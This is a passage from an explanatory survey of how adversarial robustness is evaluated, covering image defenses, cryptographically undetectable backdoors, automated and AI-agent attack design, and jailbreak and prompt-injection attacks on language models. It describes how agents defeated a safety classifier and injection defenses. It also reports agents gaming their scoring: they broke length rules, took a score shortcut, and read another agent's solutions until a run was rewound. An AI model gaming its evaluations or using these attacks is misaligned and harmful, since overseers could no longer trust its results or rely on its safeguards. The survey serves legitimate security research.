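| MeanSparse on the CIFAR-100 leader | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| SODEF on a CIFAR-10 network | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In all four cases, the network seemed more robust under AutoAttack after the addition, but a better attack showed that it was less robust than before. For MeanSparse, the better attack was Auto-PGD with BPDA. For SODEF, it was AutoAttack combined with adversarial examples transferred from the underlying network. If RobustBench ranked by AutoAttack alone, a MeanSparse network would be first. A gain of one or two points under AutoAttack from a component added after training is therefore weak evidence of progress, even when AutoAttack's figure for the original network is accurate.

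Matching columns are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they may only mean that nobody has submitted a better attack. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) improved on the best known result for 29 of 45 RobustBench defenses without adapting its attacks to any of them. The notes on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard do not credit any figure to this paper.

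The evidence is stronger for networks that many people have attacked. Researchers routinely try new attacks on Mądry and colleagues' 2017 CIFAR-10 network. By the time of the RobustBench paper, the best two attacks on the network's public leaderboard differed by 0.03 points. RobustBench still lists the network's robust accuracy as 44.04%, the figure from AutoAttack.

### Two networks with certificates

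For a few networks, a certificate shows how much AutoAttack can overstate robust accuracy. Croce and Hein tested a digit classifier trained for certification. At ε = 0.3, the certificate guarantees at least 93.32% robust accuracy, and the classifier's accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%. The true value lies between the two, so AutoAttack overstated it by at most 0.64 points, or 64 of the 10,000 test digits. Accuracy under the designers' own attack had been 96.38%, which was at least 2.4 points too high.

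Square Attack lowered accuracy the most here, to 93.97% on its own, compared with 94.88% for the best gradient attack. A tester who had dropped it to save time would have overestimated the model's robustness.

RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list includes a similar case, a small network with 32.24% certified accuracy and 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack. These two networks are not typical, however. The CIFAR-10 one classifies only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly. For networks trained without certification in mind, certified accuracy is usually far below the true robust accuracy, so it cannot confirm AutoAttack's figures for the top-ranked networks. The evidence for those figures is still that many attackers have tried and failed to lower them.

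### Warning signs

AutoAttack prints a warning when a model appears to break one of RobustBench's three conditions. It prints a second warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks finish, which is a sign of gradient masking. Croce and colleagues added the second warning because of the k-winners-take-all network. Their simple tailored attack on that network, Square Attack with 30 random starts instead of one, produced the 7.40% in the "best known" column.

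RobustBench marks entries that trigger the warning. Among the five networks with larger gaps, it marks k-winners-take-all and SODEF, the two with the largest gaps, but neither of the MeanSparse networks. The warning depends on Square Attack succeeding, so it misses masking in any defense that also resists Square Attack. The warning can also be a false alarm. On the certified digit network, Square Attack beat the best gradient attack by 0.91 points, which would probably have triggered the warning, yet AutoAttack's final figure was almost exactly right.

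Another check is to enlarge the perturbation bound. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the attack success rate against the bound and checking that the success rate keeps rising. With no bound, an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog, so a working attack should reduce accuracy to zero. If accuracy levels off above zero, the attack is failing. This check led Tramèr and colleagues to suspect the Error Correcting Codes defense.

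The check takes only a few extra runs, but an attack that works at a large bound may still fail at a small one. For example, an attack with no bound produced the catlike images in "Ensemble Everything Everywhere", but AutoAttack did badly on that paper's defense at a bound of 8/255.

### Planting adversarial examples on purpose

A more direct way to test an attack is to run it where adversarial examples are known to exist. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) compares an evaluation of a defense to a mathematical proof. A tester can show that an evaluation is unreliable without breaking the defense, just as a reader can reject a proof by finding one faulty step without disproving the theorem.

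Their test works like a unit test in software, which checks one part of a program on a case with a known answer. For each test picture, the tester does the following:

1. Make many randomly altered copies of the picture, some well inside the perturbation bound and some exactly at its edge.
2. Run the copies through every layer of the defended network except the last, and record the outputs.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, one for the inner copies and the original picture, and one for the copies at the edge. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip the picture.
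4. Run the original attack on the rebuilt network, starting from the unaltered picture.

Every copy at the edge is now an adversarial example, so a good attack should find one. The earlier layers have not changed, so if they masked the gradient before, they still do. Zimmermann and colleagues also scale the new layer's outputs to match the original logits, because very large or small logits can make an attack fail. An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the pictures.

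The test is useful only if it is hard enough. To check this, the tester also tries random changes to each picture, about as many as the number of queries the attack makes. If the random changes succeed nearly as often as the attack, the attack's high score means little. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds, then comparing the attack with random changes.

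They demonstrated this on a defense by Mustafa and colleagues. On the real defense, ordinary PGD left 32.32% accuracy, Auto-PGD 8.16% and FAB 0.71%. As they made the test harder, PGD and Auto-PGD scored lower, while FAB kept a perfect score.

They then applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defenses, all of which had overstated robustness. Eleven failed. Nobody had yet broken two of those eleven defenses, and the test results led Zimmermann and colleagues to the mistakes:

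- In a defense by Sarkar and colleagues, the attack scored only 4%. The designers had left some layers in training mode during the attack, which changed how the network behaved. After Zimmermann's team fixed this and increased the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack scored 100%. On the real defense, accuracy fell from a reported 60.15% to at most 1%.
- Yang and colleagues had proposed a detector but had attacked only the classifier. A tailored attack on both scored 99% on the test and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

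Detectors need two versions of the test. In the first, the planted examples also get past the detector, and the attack has to find one. But a detector may rarely react to the rebuilt network, so an attack could pass this version while ignoring the detector. The second version therefore requires the attack to find an example that the detector rejects. Yang and colleagues' original attack scored 26% on one version and 63% on the other.

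The test missed two weak evaluations. In one, the attack worked, but the designers had set it to move away from the network's predicted label instead of the true one. When the network was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The test cannot reveal this mistake because the rebuilt network always classifies the unaltered picture correctly. In the other case, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not make the test harder.

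An attack with a low score can still break a defense. Four of the improved attacks that had broken these defenses also failed the test, including two components of AutoAttack. Their scores suggest that a stronger attack could lower accuracy further.

Before designing their own attack, Zhang and colleagues ran a version of the test on the defense "ensemble everything everywhere". The original evaluation, which included AutoAttack, passed on only 60% of the images and missed adversarial examples that certainly existed in the other 40%. Its figure of about 62% accuracy on the real defense therefore deserved little trust. The defense's designers could have run the test themselves, since it didn't require a new attack.

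The test needs some adaptation to each defense. It suits networks whose last layer is a simple weighted sum, but Zimmermann and colleagues expect it to be difficult or impossible to apply to some others, such as classifiers built on generative models. Passing the test also does not show that an attack is good enough, since the planted examples may be easier to find than the real ones.

### Six indicators of a failed attack

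A tester can also check the attack's calculations for problems. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) defines six indicators of such problems and suggests a remedy for each.

| Indicator | When it triggers | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | Tiny random changes to the picture shift the loss by an average of 10% or more | Average over random draws (EOT) |
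| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example along the way but returned a different picture | Return the best picture found |
| Incomplete optimization | The last ten steps still account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | More steps or a larger step size |
| Transfer failure | The altered picture fools the stand-in model but not the real defense | Attack the complete defense |
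| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no perturbation bound | A different loss |

The first two checks come before the attack and use a small sample of pictures, because a full run would be pointless if the gradients were useless. The silent success indicator catches a bug that Pintor and colleagues found in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries. AutoAttack can return unaltered pictures, a related problem that misled SODEF's designers.

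Pintor and colleagues tried the indicators on seven defenses, most of which other researchers had already shown to be weaker than claimed. Every original evaluation triggered at least one indicator. Accuracy on 100 test pictures was between 32% and 95% under the original attacks and between 0% and 9% after the remedies. No indicator triggered on two evaluations that the team considered sound, one of an undefended network and one of an adversarially trained network.

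The indicators also triggered on AutoAttack's own components when these did badly. One defense JPEG-compresses each picture before classifying it. The better of the two Auto-PGD versions left the defense with 51% accuracy, and the transfer failure indicator triggered because the attack had ignored the compression. An attack using BPDA and a different objective cut accuracy to about 1%. The indicators are useful here because they don't require running Square Attack, which takes much more computation.

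The evidence for the last indicator is less convincing. Pintor and colleagues ran Auto-PGD without a bound on the perturbation, using ten pictures for each of six recently published networks, five of them from RobustBench. The attack failed on at least two pictures for every network, and they concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. Yet RobustBench still lists two of these networks, by Carmon and colleagues and by Ding and colleagues, at exactly the robust accuracies AutoAttack measured, 59.53% and 41.44%. Either a better attack exists and nobody has found it, or the indicator gave a false alarm. The second explanation is plausible, because an unbounded attack can move far from the original picture and get stuck in a region that an attack limited to 8/255 would never reach.

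Pintor and colleagues also warn that a stronger attack may exist even when none of the six indicators detects a problem. Like software tests, the indicators find known kinds of faults.

### What a pass is worth

How much a good score should reassure us depends on how often the suite misses weak defenses and how common weak defenses are. As a hypothetical example, suppose only 10 of 100 defenses are about as robust as claimed. The suite exposes 80% of the other 90, which is 72, and misses 18. If all 10 sound defenses pass, then only 10 of the 28 defenses that pass, or 36%, are about as robust as claimed.

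In general, if a share p of the defenses is sound and the suite exposes a share d of the weak ones, the chance that a defense that passes is sound is

$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)(1-d)}$$

The next table, also with invented numbers, shows how much this depends on the kind of defense.

| Sound defenses out of 100 | Share of weak ones exposed | Sound passes | Weak passes | Chance that a pass is right |
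|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 10 | 18 | 36% |
| 10 | 30% | 10 | 63 | 14% |
| 60 | 80% | 60 | 8 | 88% |

The second row might describe random or otherwise unusual defenses, and the third might describe variants of adversarial training. RobustBench's entry conditions exclude defenses that are often weak and whose weaknesses the suite often misses, and for both reasons a pass is more informative there. The same score can therefore be good evidence of robustness for one network and poor evidence for another.

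Now suppose experts design a tailored attack for each of the 28 defenses in the first row, and these attacks expose 90% of the 18 weak ones. On average, 1.8 weak defenses remain alongside the 10 sound ones, so a defense that survives both tests is sound about 85% of the time. The 90% rate has to hold for these 18 in particular, which are probably harder to expose than the average weak defense because they have already survived the suite. If the tailored attacks mostly repeat the suite, they will expose far fewer of them.

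### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

All these checks assume that a sufficiently good attack would find the weakness. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that this assumption can be false when the person who trains the model is malicious.

In one example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company builds in a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the classifier's decision by slightly altering the application. The company could then sell applicants a tiny change to the requested amount that guarantees approval. The bank would find nothing unusual when it tested the classifier's accuracy and robustness.

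A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the altered model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Proofs of undetectability depend on what the tester can see and on standard assumptions from cryptography and complexity theory.

| Models covered | What the tester can see | Assumption |
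|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Only the model's answers to chosen inputs | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) |
| Networks with one hidden layer of random cosine features | All weights and the training data | Certain problems about short vectors in high-dimensional grids are hard, even for quantum computers |
| Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units | All weights and the training data | It is hard to detect a faint pattern hidden in a few coordinates of random data |

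The first result uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The trainer adds a signature checker to the model that reads one part of the input as a message and another as its signature, and determines the output when the signature is valid. Without the key, nobody can efficiently find an input on which the altered and original models disagree, even with full access to the altered model. However, someone who inspects the model may notice the checker, so this backdoor is undetectable only to a tester limited to queries.

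The other two results are stronger because they hold even when the tester sees everything. The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that set the first layer. No efficient test can distinguish the tampered numbers from random ones, but they contain a hidden pattern that serves as the key. For the cosine networks, adding the key to any input flips the decision, but anyone who sees one input before and after the change can work out the key and reuse it.

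Suppose an honest training method produced networks with no adversarial examples. If the trainer could plant an undetectable backdoor in such a network, every input would have an adversarial example, but every efficient test would give the same result as on an honestly trained network. This applies to AutoAttack, an expert's tailored attack and any efficient certification method, because a different result would make the backdoor detectable.

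The theorems concern a malicious trainer and do not imply that honestly trained networks have hidden weaknesses. The results for a tester with full access cover only shallow networks with a random first layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues call these results a proof of concept. They left open whether such a backdoor could survive if the trainer then trained all the layers, as is usual for modern networks.

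The attacker also needs more control than the ability to add mislabeled training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers a backdoor that the model learns only from the labels of such data. If training can teach the model which inputs should trigger the backdoor, a defender with as many labeled examples can learn the rule by running the same training. A rule too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard to plant this way. The proof assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, so it doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice the backdoor. The result doesn't apply to Goldwasser's constructions because the trainer controls the random numbers or the weights directly.

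Further training by the buyer may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved, without relying on unproven assumptions, that a trainer can rewrite any network, adding one layer, so that its answers stay the same and gradient descent never changes its weights. The buyer could instead supply the random numbers for training and demand proof that the trainer used them, but this requires an agreed training method and much more computation.

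Another option is to add random noise to each input and average the model's answers over several draws. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this protects against any change much smaller than the noise, whatever the trainer has hidden in the model. Their proof that the averaged model also stays accurate assumes that the correct answers and the distribution of inputs vary smoothly. More noise protects against larger changes but makes the model less accurate, and a trainer who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that uses a change too large for the noise to protect against.

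## Can the tailoring of attacks be automated?

Tramèr's team concluded in 2020 that people have to tailor attacks by hand. But most of the team's attacks combined familiar parts, and a computer can try many such combinations quickly. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) presents Adaptive AutoAttack, a search program that does this.

### Searching through known parts

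The program chooses among eight basic attacks, including PGD and all of AutoAttack's components, each with adjustable settings. The loss can take any of five forms, use logits or probabilities, and push a picture away from the true class, toward a wrong one, or both, which makes 30 combinations. The program can also alter a copy of the network to make it easier to attack. It may delete any layer whose input and output have the same size, or keep the layer and use BPDA with one of three stand-ins. An adversarial example found on the copy counts only if it also fools the real defense.

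The program first tries every possible change to the network, tests each with Auto-PGD, and keeps the one that helps the attack most. It then tries 64 attacks on 100 images, choosing each one based on the results so far. It runs the best 16 on 200 images, and the best 4 of those on 400. Choosing one attack this way takes 11,200 attacks on single images, while running all 64 candidates on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take 640,000. The program then sets aside the images on which the chosen attack succeeded and searches again on the rest, until it has a sequence of three attacks.

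Yao and colleagues tried the program on 24 defenses for CIFAR-10. They added BPDA to AutoAttack to make the comparison fair, because AutoAttack's gradient attacks would otherwise have failed on some of them. The table shows results for five of the 24 defenses, including a second, larger search for two of the five.

| Defense | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy under the searched attack | Minutes, AutoAttack | Minutes, searched attack | Minutes, search |
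|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training by Gowal and colleagues | 62.80% | 62.79% | 818 | 226 | 761 |
| k-winners-take-all, adversarially trained (ε = 4/255) | 64.91% | 63.56% | 157 | 100 | 179 |
| The same, with a longer time limit | 64.91% | 17.70% | 157 | 2,280 | 1,548 |
| Detector by Stutz and colleagues | 77.64% | 39.54% | 101 | 108 | 296 |
| The same, with eight attacks instead of three | 77.64% | 26.87% | 101 | 205 | 659 |
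| Adversarial training with random rotation | 49.53% | 41.99% | 255 | 462 | 900 |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (detector) | 6.25% | 3.07% | 110 | 56 | 502 |

When the larger searches are included, the program found attacks that lowered accuracy at least 3 points further than AutoAttack did on ten of the 24 defenses, and the largest gap was 50.8 points. With the standard settings alone, it did so on nine defenses, and the largest gap was 38.1 points.

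The k-winners-take-all rows show how much the time limit can matter. Under the standard limit, the defense looked almost as robust as it had under AutoAttack. When Yao and colleagues allowed each attack 30 seconds per picture, accuracy fell by another 46 points. The search and the final attack together took almost 64 hours on one graphics card, compared with under three hours for AutoAttack.

On five adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, the program's results were within 0.1 points of AutoAttack's, which agrees with the other evidence that AutoAttack suits such networks. The new attacks ran 1.5 to 3.6 times as fast as AutoAttack, excluding search time. With the search included, they took longer than one run of AutoAttack on all five networks. The search saves time only for someone who will attack the same network, or very similar ones, many times.

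Yao and colleagues also compared the program with human-designed attacks that were not among its components. The designers of the Stutz detector had written a tailored attack that reduced its accuracy to 36.9%, or to 31.6% in combination with black-box attacks. The program's sequence of eight attacks reduced it to 26.87%. For k-winners-take-all at ε = 8/255, Yao and colleagues removed from the program the noise-based gradient estimate that Tramèr's team had used to reach 0.16%. Without it, the program reached 2.31%, while AutoAttack reached 5.40%. On Turning a Weakness into a Strength, where Tramèr's team had reached 0%, the program chose a rather weak version of PGD. The weakness helped because the attack didn't make the network overconfident and so didn't trigger the detector.

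Some of these choices are hard to make by reasoning alone. For thermometer encoding, the best stand-in for BPDA was a small two-layer network, which left 3.7% accuracy, compared with 18.5% for the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. For a defense that compresses images as JPEGs, the identity function worked better, leaving 9.6% accuracy compared with 14.9% for the two-layer network. A person might guess the better function in either case, but the program finds it by trying both.

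The search can only use parts that people have given it. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this, and they expected experts to keep designing new kinds of attack. CrossMax, the scoring rule in "Ensemble everything everywhere", is a possible example of this limit. The program could delete the rule's two subtractions but not its last step, because that step changes the size of its input by reducing the scores of several layers to one score per class. Zhang's team replaced the whole rule with an average because they understood what it was for. The program also works only from the defense's code, so it can't use hints in the paper, such as an implausibly high accuracy at a huge ε.

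### Faster suites

Two methods from 2022 also have "auto" in their names but do much less tailoring. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) changes only where PGD starts and how it divides its effort among pictures. The attack records which starting directions led to success in its first round and favors similar ones later. At each restart, it also drops more of the pictures on which it is making the least progress.

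Across 47 networks, the method lowered accuracy by an average of 0.1 points more than AutoAttack did, with about a tenth of the forward passes and a fifth of the backward passes. The largest improvement in the main results was under half a point. The method greatly reduces the computation needed for testing, but it didn't show that any defense AutoAttack had rated strong was actually weak.

AutoAE, by Liu, Peng and Tang, builds a suite automatically by repeatedly adding the attack that breaks the most additional pictures per step of computation. They proved that, on the pictures used to build it, the suite achieves at least 63% of the success rate of the best possible suite made from the same attacks in the same number of steps. But they built it on only two older adversarially trained networks, and most of its 29 new records on RobustBench were tiny improvements, such as lowering robust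 accuracy from AutoAttack's 66.58% to 66.53%. AutoAE automates the selection of attacks that Croce and Hein did for AutoAttack, and it produces another fixed suite.

### AI agents and other people's code

A language model that can write programs isn't limited to a list of parts. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could break published image defenses on their own. An agent here is a language model that can read and write files, run code, and choose its next action based on the results.

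The agent gets the defense's source code, a working version of the classifier, 1,000 pictures, and a bound, ε, on how much it can alter each one. It may also receive the paper that proposed the defense. It has to return altered pictures within the bound. The defense counts as broken if its accuracy on them is less than half its accuracy on unaltered pictures. The benchmark sets no limit on attempts or computing time, and a short script can check the result.

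According to an earlier version of the paper, the team looked for realistic defenses by starting with more than 600,000 papers and narrowing them down to 211 that proposed sufficiently different defenses and came with code. Most of the code wouldn't run even after a few hours of work, which left 51 implementations from 46 papers. The benchmark's other 24 defenses come from a self-study course, for which experts had rewritten known defenses to be short and easy to analyze.

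| Agent's model | Course defenses broken | Research defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (earlier version of the paper) | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 broke almost the same number of the defenses written as course exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the research defenses.

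The research code was much harder partly because the agents often failed before they could start an attack. The team had divided the task into four steps to see where each agent got stuck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 defenses to classify a picture in the required form. It obtained gradients for 22, carried out a successful one-step attack on 13, and broke 11 with PGD. Half of its 40 failures therefore came before it had a network to attack. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because the models kept calling functions that the old version doesn't have.

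These are software engineering problems, and people have them too. But the agents also did badly at tailoring the attacks. When PGD failed because the gradient was masked, Claude 3.7 Sonnet never found the right fix. In one case, it replaced a component that had no usable gradient with a function that added up the pixel values, which produced a gradient but not a useful one. Giving the agents the paper that described a successful attack on a defense didn't help them much.

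No agent could reach a 100% success rate, because some of the defenses are fairly robust. AutoAttack, for example, leaves Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network with slightly more than half its clean accuracy, so it would narrowly miss the threshold for success. A success also doesn't prove that the agent tailored its attack, because an attack without gradients is enough to break some of the weaker defenses. The team also warn against treating a success as conclusive evidence against a defense, since they may have run some of the defenses with poor settings.

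The attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense in the earlier version. At that price, a tester could run an agent on every new defense and call in an expert only for those the agent fails to break.

All these scores are from mid-2025. Nobody appears to have published a score for a later model, or an attack that an agent devised against an image defense in 2026. The team's public run logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, include no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Coding agents have improved a great deal since Opus 4, so 37% is probably well below what current ones could do, especially where the obstacle was old or messy code. It is unclear how much better they have become at getting around masked gradients.

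### Agents that write new attack algorithms

The best evidence from newer models comes from attacks on language models. *Claudini* (2026) studies attacks that append a short string of text to a model's input to force a particular response. The string often looks like gibberish, and a program finds it using the model's gradients, much as PGD does with pixels. Researchers had already published more than 30 such programs.

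Claudini gives a coding agent a library of these programs, their past results and a script that scores any new program within a fixed amount of computation. The agent, mostly Claude Opus 4.6, writes a new program, runs it, studies the score and tries again. Each attempt goes into the library so that later ones can build on it. The final test uses targets the agent has never seen.

One experiment targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. An attack succeeded if it got the model to label a harmful request safe. The agent developed its attacks on a single request, and the team tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best existing program succeeded on 48% of the 40. The team ran the agent twice, for 100 attempts each time, and the best programs from the two runs succeeded on 75% and 80%. With only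 40 requests, each figure could be off by 12 points or more, but the improvement over the existing programs is too large to be mostly luck.

In another experiment, the agent practiced on three smaller models, trying to make them produce random strings of text. The team then ran the agent's best program against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. The agent's program succeeded on all 50 test cases (100%), compared with 82% for the best existing program after thorough tuning.

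Both results are impressive, but they are evidence for different things. The agent had never seen Meta-SecAlign, so its attack on that model wasn't tailored. It was a better general attack, the kind that belongs in a standard suite. The first experiment is closer to tailoring, since the agent worked directly on the target model, but it was improving a numerical score and didn't have to figure out how a defense worked. *Claudini* draws this contrast with AutoAdvExBench, where an agent has to produce adversarial examples for one particular defense.

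The agent's methods were also less original than the results might suggest. It mostly combined ideas from existing programs and adjusted their settings, much like Yao's search program, except that it could also rewrite the code. When the team took away the library and left it with one older program and internet access, its best loss on the practice task rose from 0.12 to 2.12 (lower is better). Its few new ideas were mostly ways to restart a search that had stopped improving. The team suspect that their setup partly explains the lack of new ideas, because the agent had to run a complete attack to test even a small one.

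Still, this easily beat conventional automatic tuning. The team gave a standard tuning program 100 trials on each of 25 existing methods, and the agent beat the best of those 2,500 trials by its sixth attempt. If recombination was most of what experts did in 2020, a program that recombines well can do much of their work.

The agents also cheated. Late in the first run against the safeguard model, Claude began using longer strings than the rules allowed and searching for lucky random seeds. This improved its practice score but didn't help on the unseen requests. GPT-5.5, another model the team tried, found a shortcut within eight attempts that raised its score to an excellent level without improving the attack, and the team told it to stop. In a separate run, it found that Claude was working on the same computers, looked at Claude's solutions and tried to build on them, so the team had to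 stop the run and rewind it. An automated attacker therefore needs a hidden test set, limits on what it can access, and someone who reads the logs.

The team argue that a defense should have to survive attacks from such an agent before anyone takes its robustness claim seriously. This seems reasonable as a minimum test, since the agent is much cheaper than an expert and at least as strong as the published attacks it starts from. But it can replace an expert only if it can also recognize when the score itself is wrong, as it was for the defense with dummy classes. An agent that improved AutoAttack's usual objective there would have gotten better at reaching the harmless dummy outputs.

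### What stays fixed

Like AutoAttack, a search program or an agent gives everyone the same procedure to follow, but that procedure produces a different attack for each defense. These methods vary in how much of the attack they fix in advance.

| Method | What stays the same | What changes with the defense |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | Attacks, losses, number of steps | Step sizes |
| AutoAE | Attacks and number of steps, chosen once | Step sizes |
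| Liu, Cheng and colleagues | Loss and basic attack | Starting points, effort per picture |
| Yao and colleagues | List of parts, search rule, time limit | Attacks, losses, changes to the network |
| *Claudini*, when aimed at one model | Starting library, scoring script, computation | The attack program itself |

In *AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026), an agent writes programs that generate jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a language model to break its safety rules. The agent may edit only one file. It cannot change the scoring code, the target models or the three models that judge the answers, and every cycle has the same time limit. The researchers varied how freely the agent could edit its file. In the later cycles, attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded 46% of the time when the agent could change only numerical settings, 64% when it could also add new prompt templates, and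 79% when it could rewrite the whole program. A score from such a test is hard to interpret without knowing which of these rules applied.

The number of rounds an attacker gets matters just as much. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, had language models attack AI agents over several rounds, changing tactics after each response. The attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time when only the first round counted, and 7.9–16.8% of the time with 15 rounds. Fixing the number of rounds makes comparisons between defenses fair, at least in the effort spent attacking each one. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) allows up to ten rounds of search against each defense and carries nothing over to the next, though a defense that withstands all ten may still fail against a longer attack.

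Results also depend on which model does the attacking. Claudini tested four agents on the same task. The table shows the loss their best programs reached on unseen targets, excluding GPT-5.5's shortcut, and, where reported, how often the programs succeeded against Meta-SecAlign-70B.

| Agent's model | Loss on unseen targets (lower is better) | Success against Meta-SecAlign-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.24 | 100% |
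| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.26 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.10 | 92% |
| GLM-5.1 | 3.64 | not reported |
| Best existing program, tuned | 2.45 | 82% |

A tester who had used only GLM-5.1 would have concluded that agents were worse than ordinary tuning. Using several models helps, because they find different weaknesses. Jain and colleagues pooled the results of three attacking models and got 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best single model found, though with three times as many attempts.

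Two runs with the same model and budget can turn out differently. Claudini's two runs against the safeguard model produced very different programs, although their success rates were only five points apart. The accuracy figures from Yao's program varied by less than 0.2 points across three runs. For a test program, consistent scores matter more than similar attacks, but two or three runs are too few to show how often an agent will do unusually badly. *Auto-ART* (2026) proposes fixing the agent's instructions, tools, randomness setting and number of turns, and reporting a confidence interval with each success rate. This would make the results easier to reproduce, but only while the same version of the model remains available.

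The argument that Tramèr's team made against fixed attacks also applies to a fixed procedure for tailoring attacks. Anyone who can run the procedure can keep changing a defense until it passes. This is harder than passing AutoAttack, since the attack changes with the defense, but a designer with enough computing time could still find a weakness that this agent keeps missing.

An automated procedure can also be weak even when nobody is trying to fool it. *AutoDojo* (2026) is a benchmark that adapts its prompt injections to each defense. *APEX* (2026), which proposes a defense for AI agents, ran it against DeepSeek-V4-Flash and found that the adapted attacks succeeded little more often than the original fixed ones. *APEX* took this as a sign that the attack was too weak to be a useful test, and did not count the result as evidence for its defense.

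## Do fixed test sets mislead in the same way for language models?

A jailbreak comes from a language model's user, while a prompt injection comes from a third party who hides it in something the model reads, such as an email or a web page.

Neither attack has a natural perturbation bound. A picture of a cat still looks like a cat after a change of 8/255, but no similar distance shows whether two texts mean the same thing, and an injected message has no original to stay close to. The threat model instead limits where the attacker can write, what they know and how often they can try. In *AutoDojo*, the attacker can insert text at a marked spot in a document, such as a bill, but cannot change the rest. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, the attacker controls a pop-up on a web page and can use at most eight words for its title, 40 for its body and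 three for its button. Text has no true label either, so testers count how often the model gives a forbidden answer or takes the action the attacker wanted. The percentages below are attack success rates unless noted, so lower is better for the defense.

The usual test for language model defenses is a static set of attack texts written before the defense existed. This is a weaker test than AutoAttack, which follows a fixed procedure but computes new images for every network. The closest equivalent for images is to replay adversarial examples made for another network. Such examples barely affected Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, although direct attacks nearly halved its accuracy.

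### Twelve defenses

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve defenses, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero. They chose defenses of four kinds:

- **Prompting:** Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. RPO adds a prompt optimized to resist known jailbreaks.
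- **Training:** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- **Filtering:** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor use a separate detector to screen what goes into or comes out of the model.
- **Secret knowledge:** Data Sentinel asks a second model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the untrusted text, and raises an alarm if it fails. MELON runs the agent again with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the untrusted text probably caused it.

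For each defense, the team picked the attacks they expected to work best. The automated attacks all propose a text, score the result, and use the most promising attempts to write the next ones. One, applied only to RPO, uses the model's gradients to choose replacement words. Another uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attacks. That model gets five tries per session, sees the output and score after each, and learns from 32 sessions per example. In the search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites earlier attempts and a second model scores the results from 1 to 10, for at most 800 queries. The team also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

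The reinforcement learning attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, compared with 96% for the gradient attack. It succeeded 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers and in every case the team tried against StruQ. It also got past Data Sentinel every time and made the model do a different task about as accurately as an undefended model would.

The team tested the other eight defenses on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles messages, travel bookings and office work in a simulated environment. The table compares the benchmark's fixed, hand-written injection with the search attack on about 80 cases, using two models as the agent. Meta-SecAlign is one of the twelve defenses, so its row with no added defense shows how it performed alone. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that the Gemini agent completed.

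| Added defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | Meta-SecAlign, fixed | Meta-SecAlign, search | Tasks completed (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 5% | 96% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 1% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 4% | 99% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 6% | 94% | 39% |
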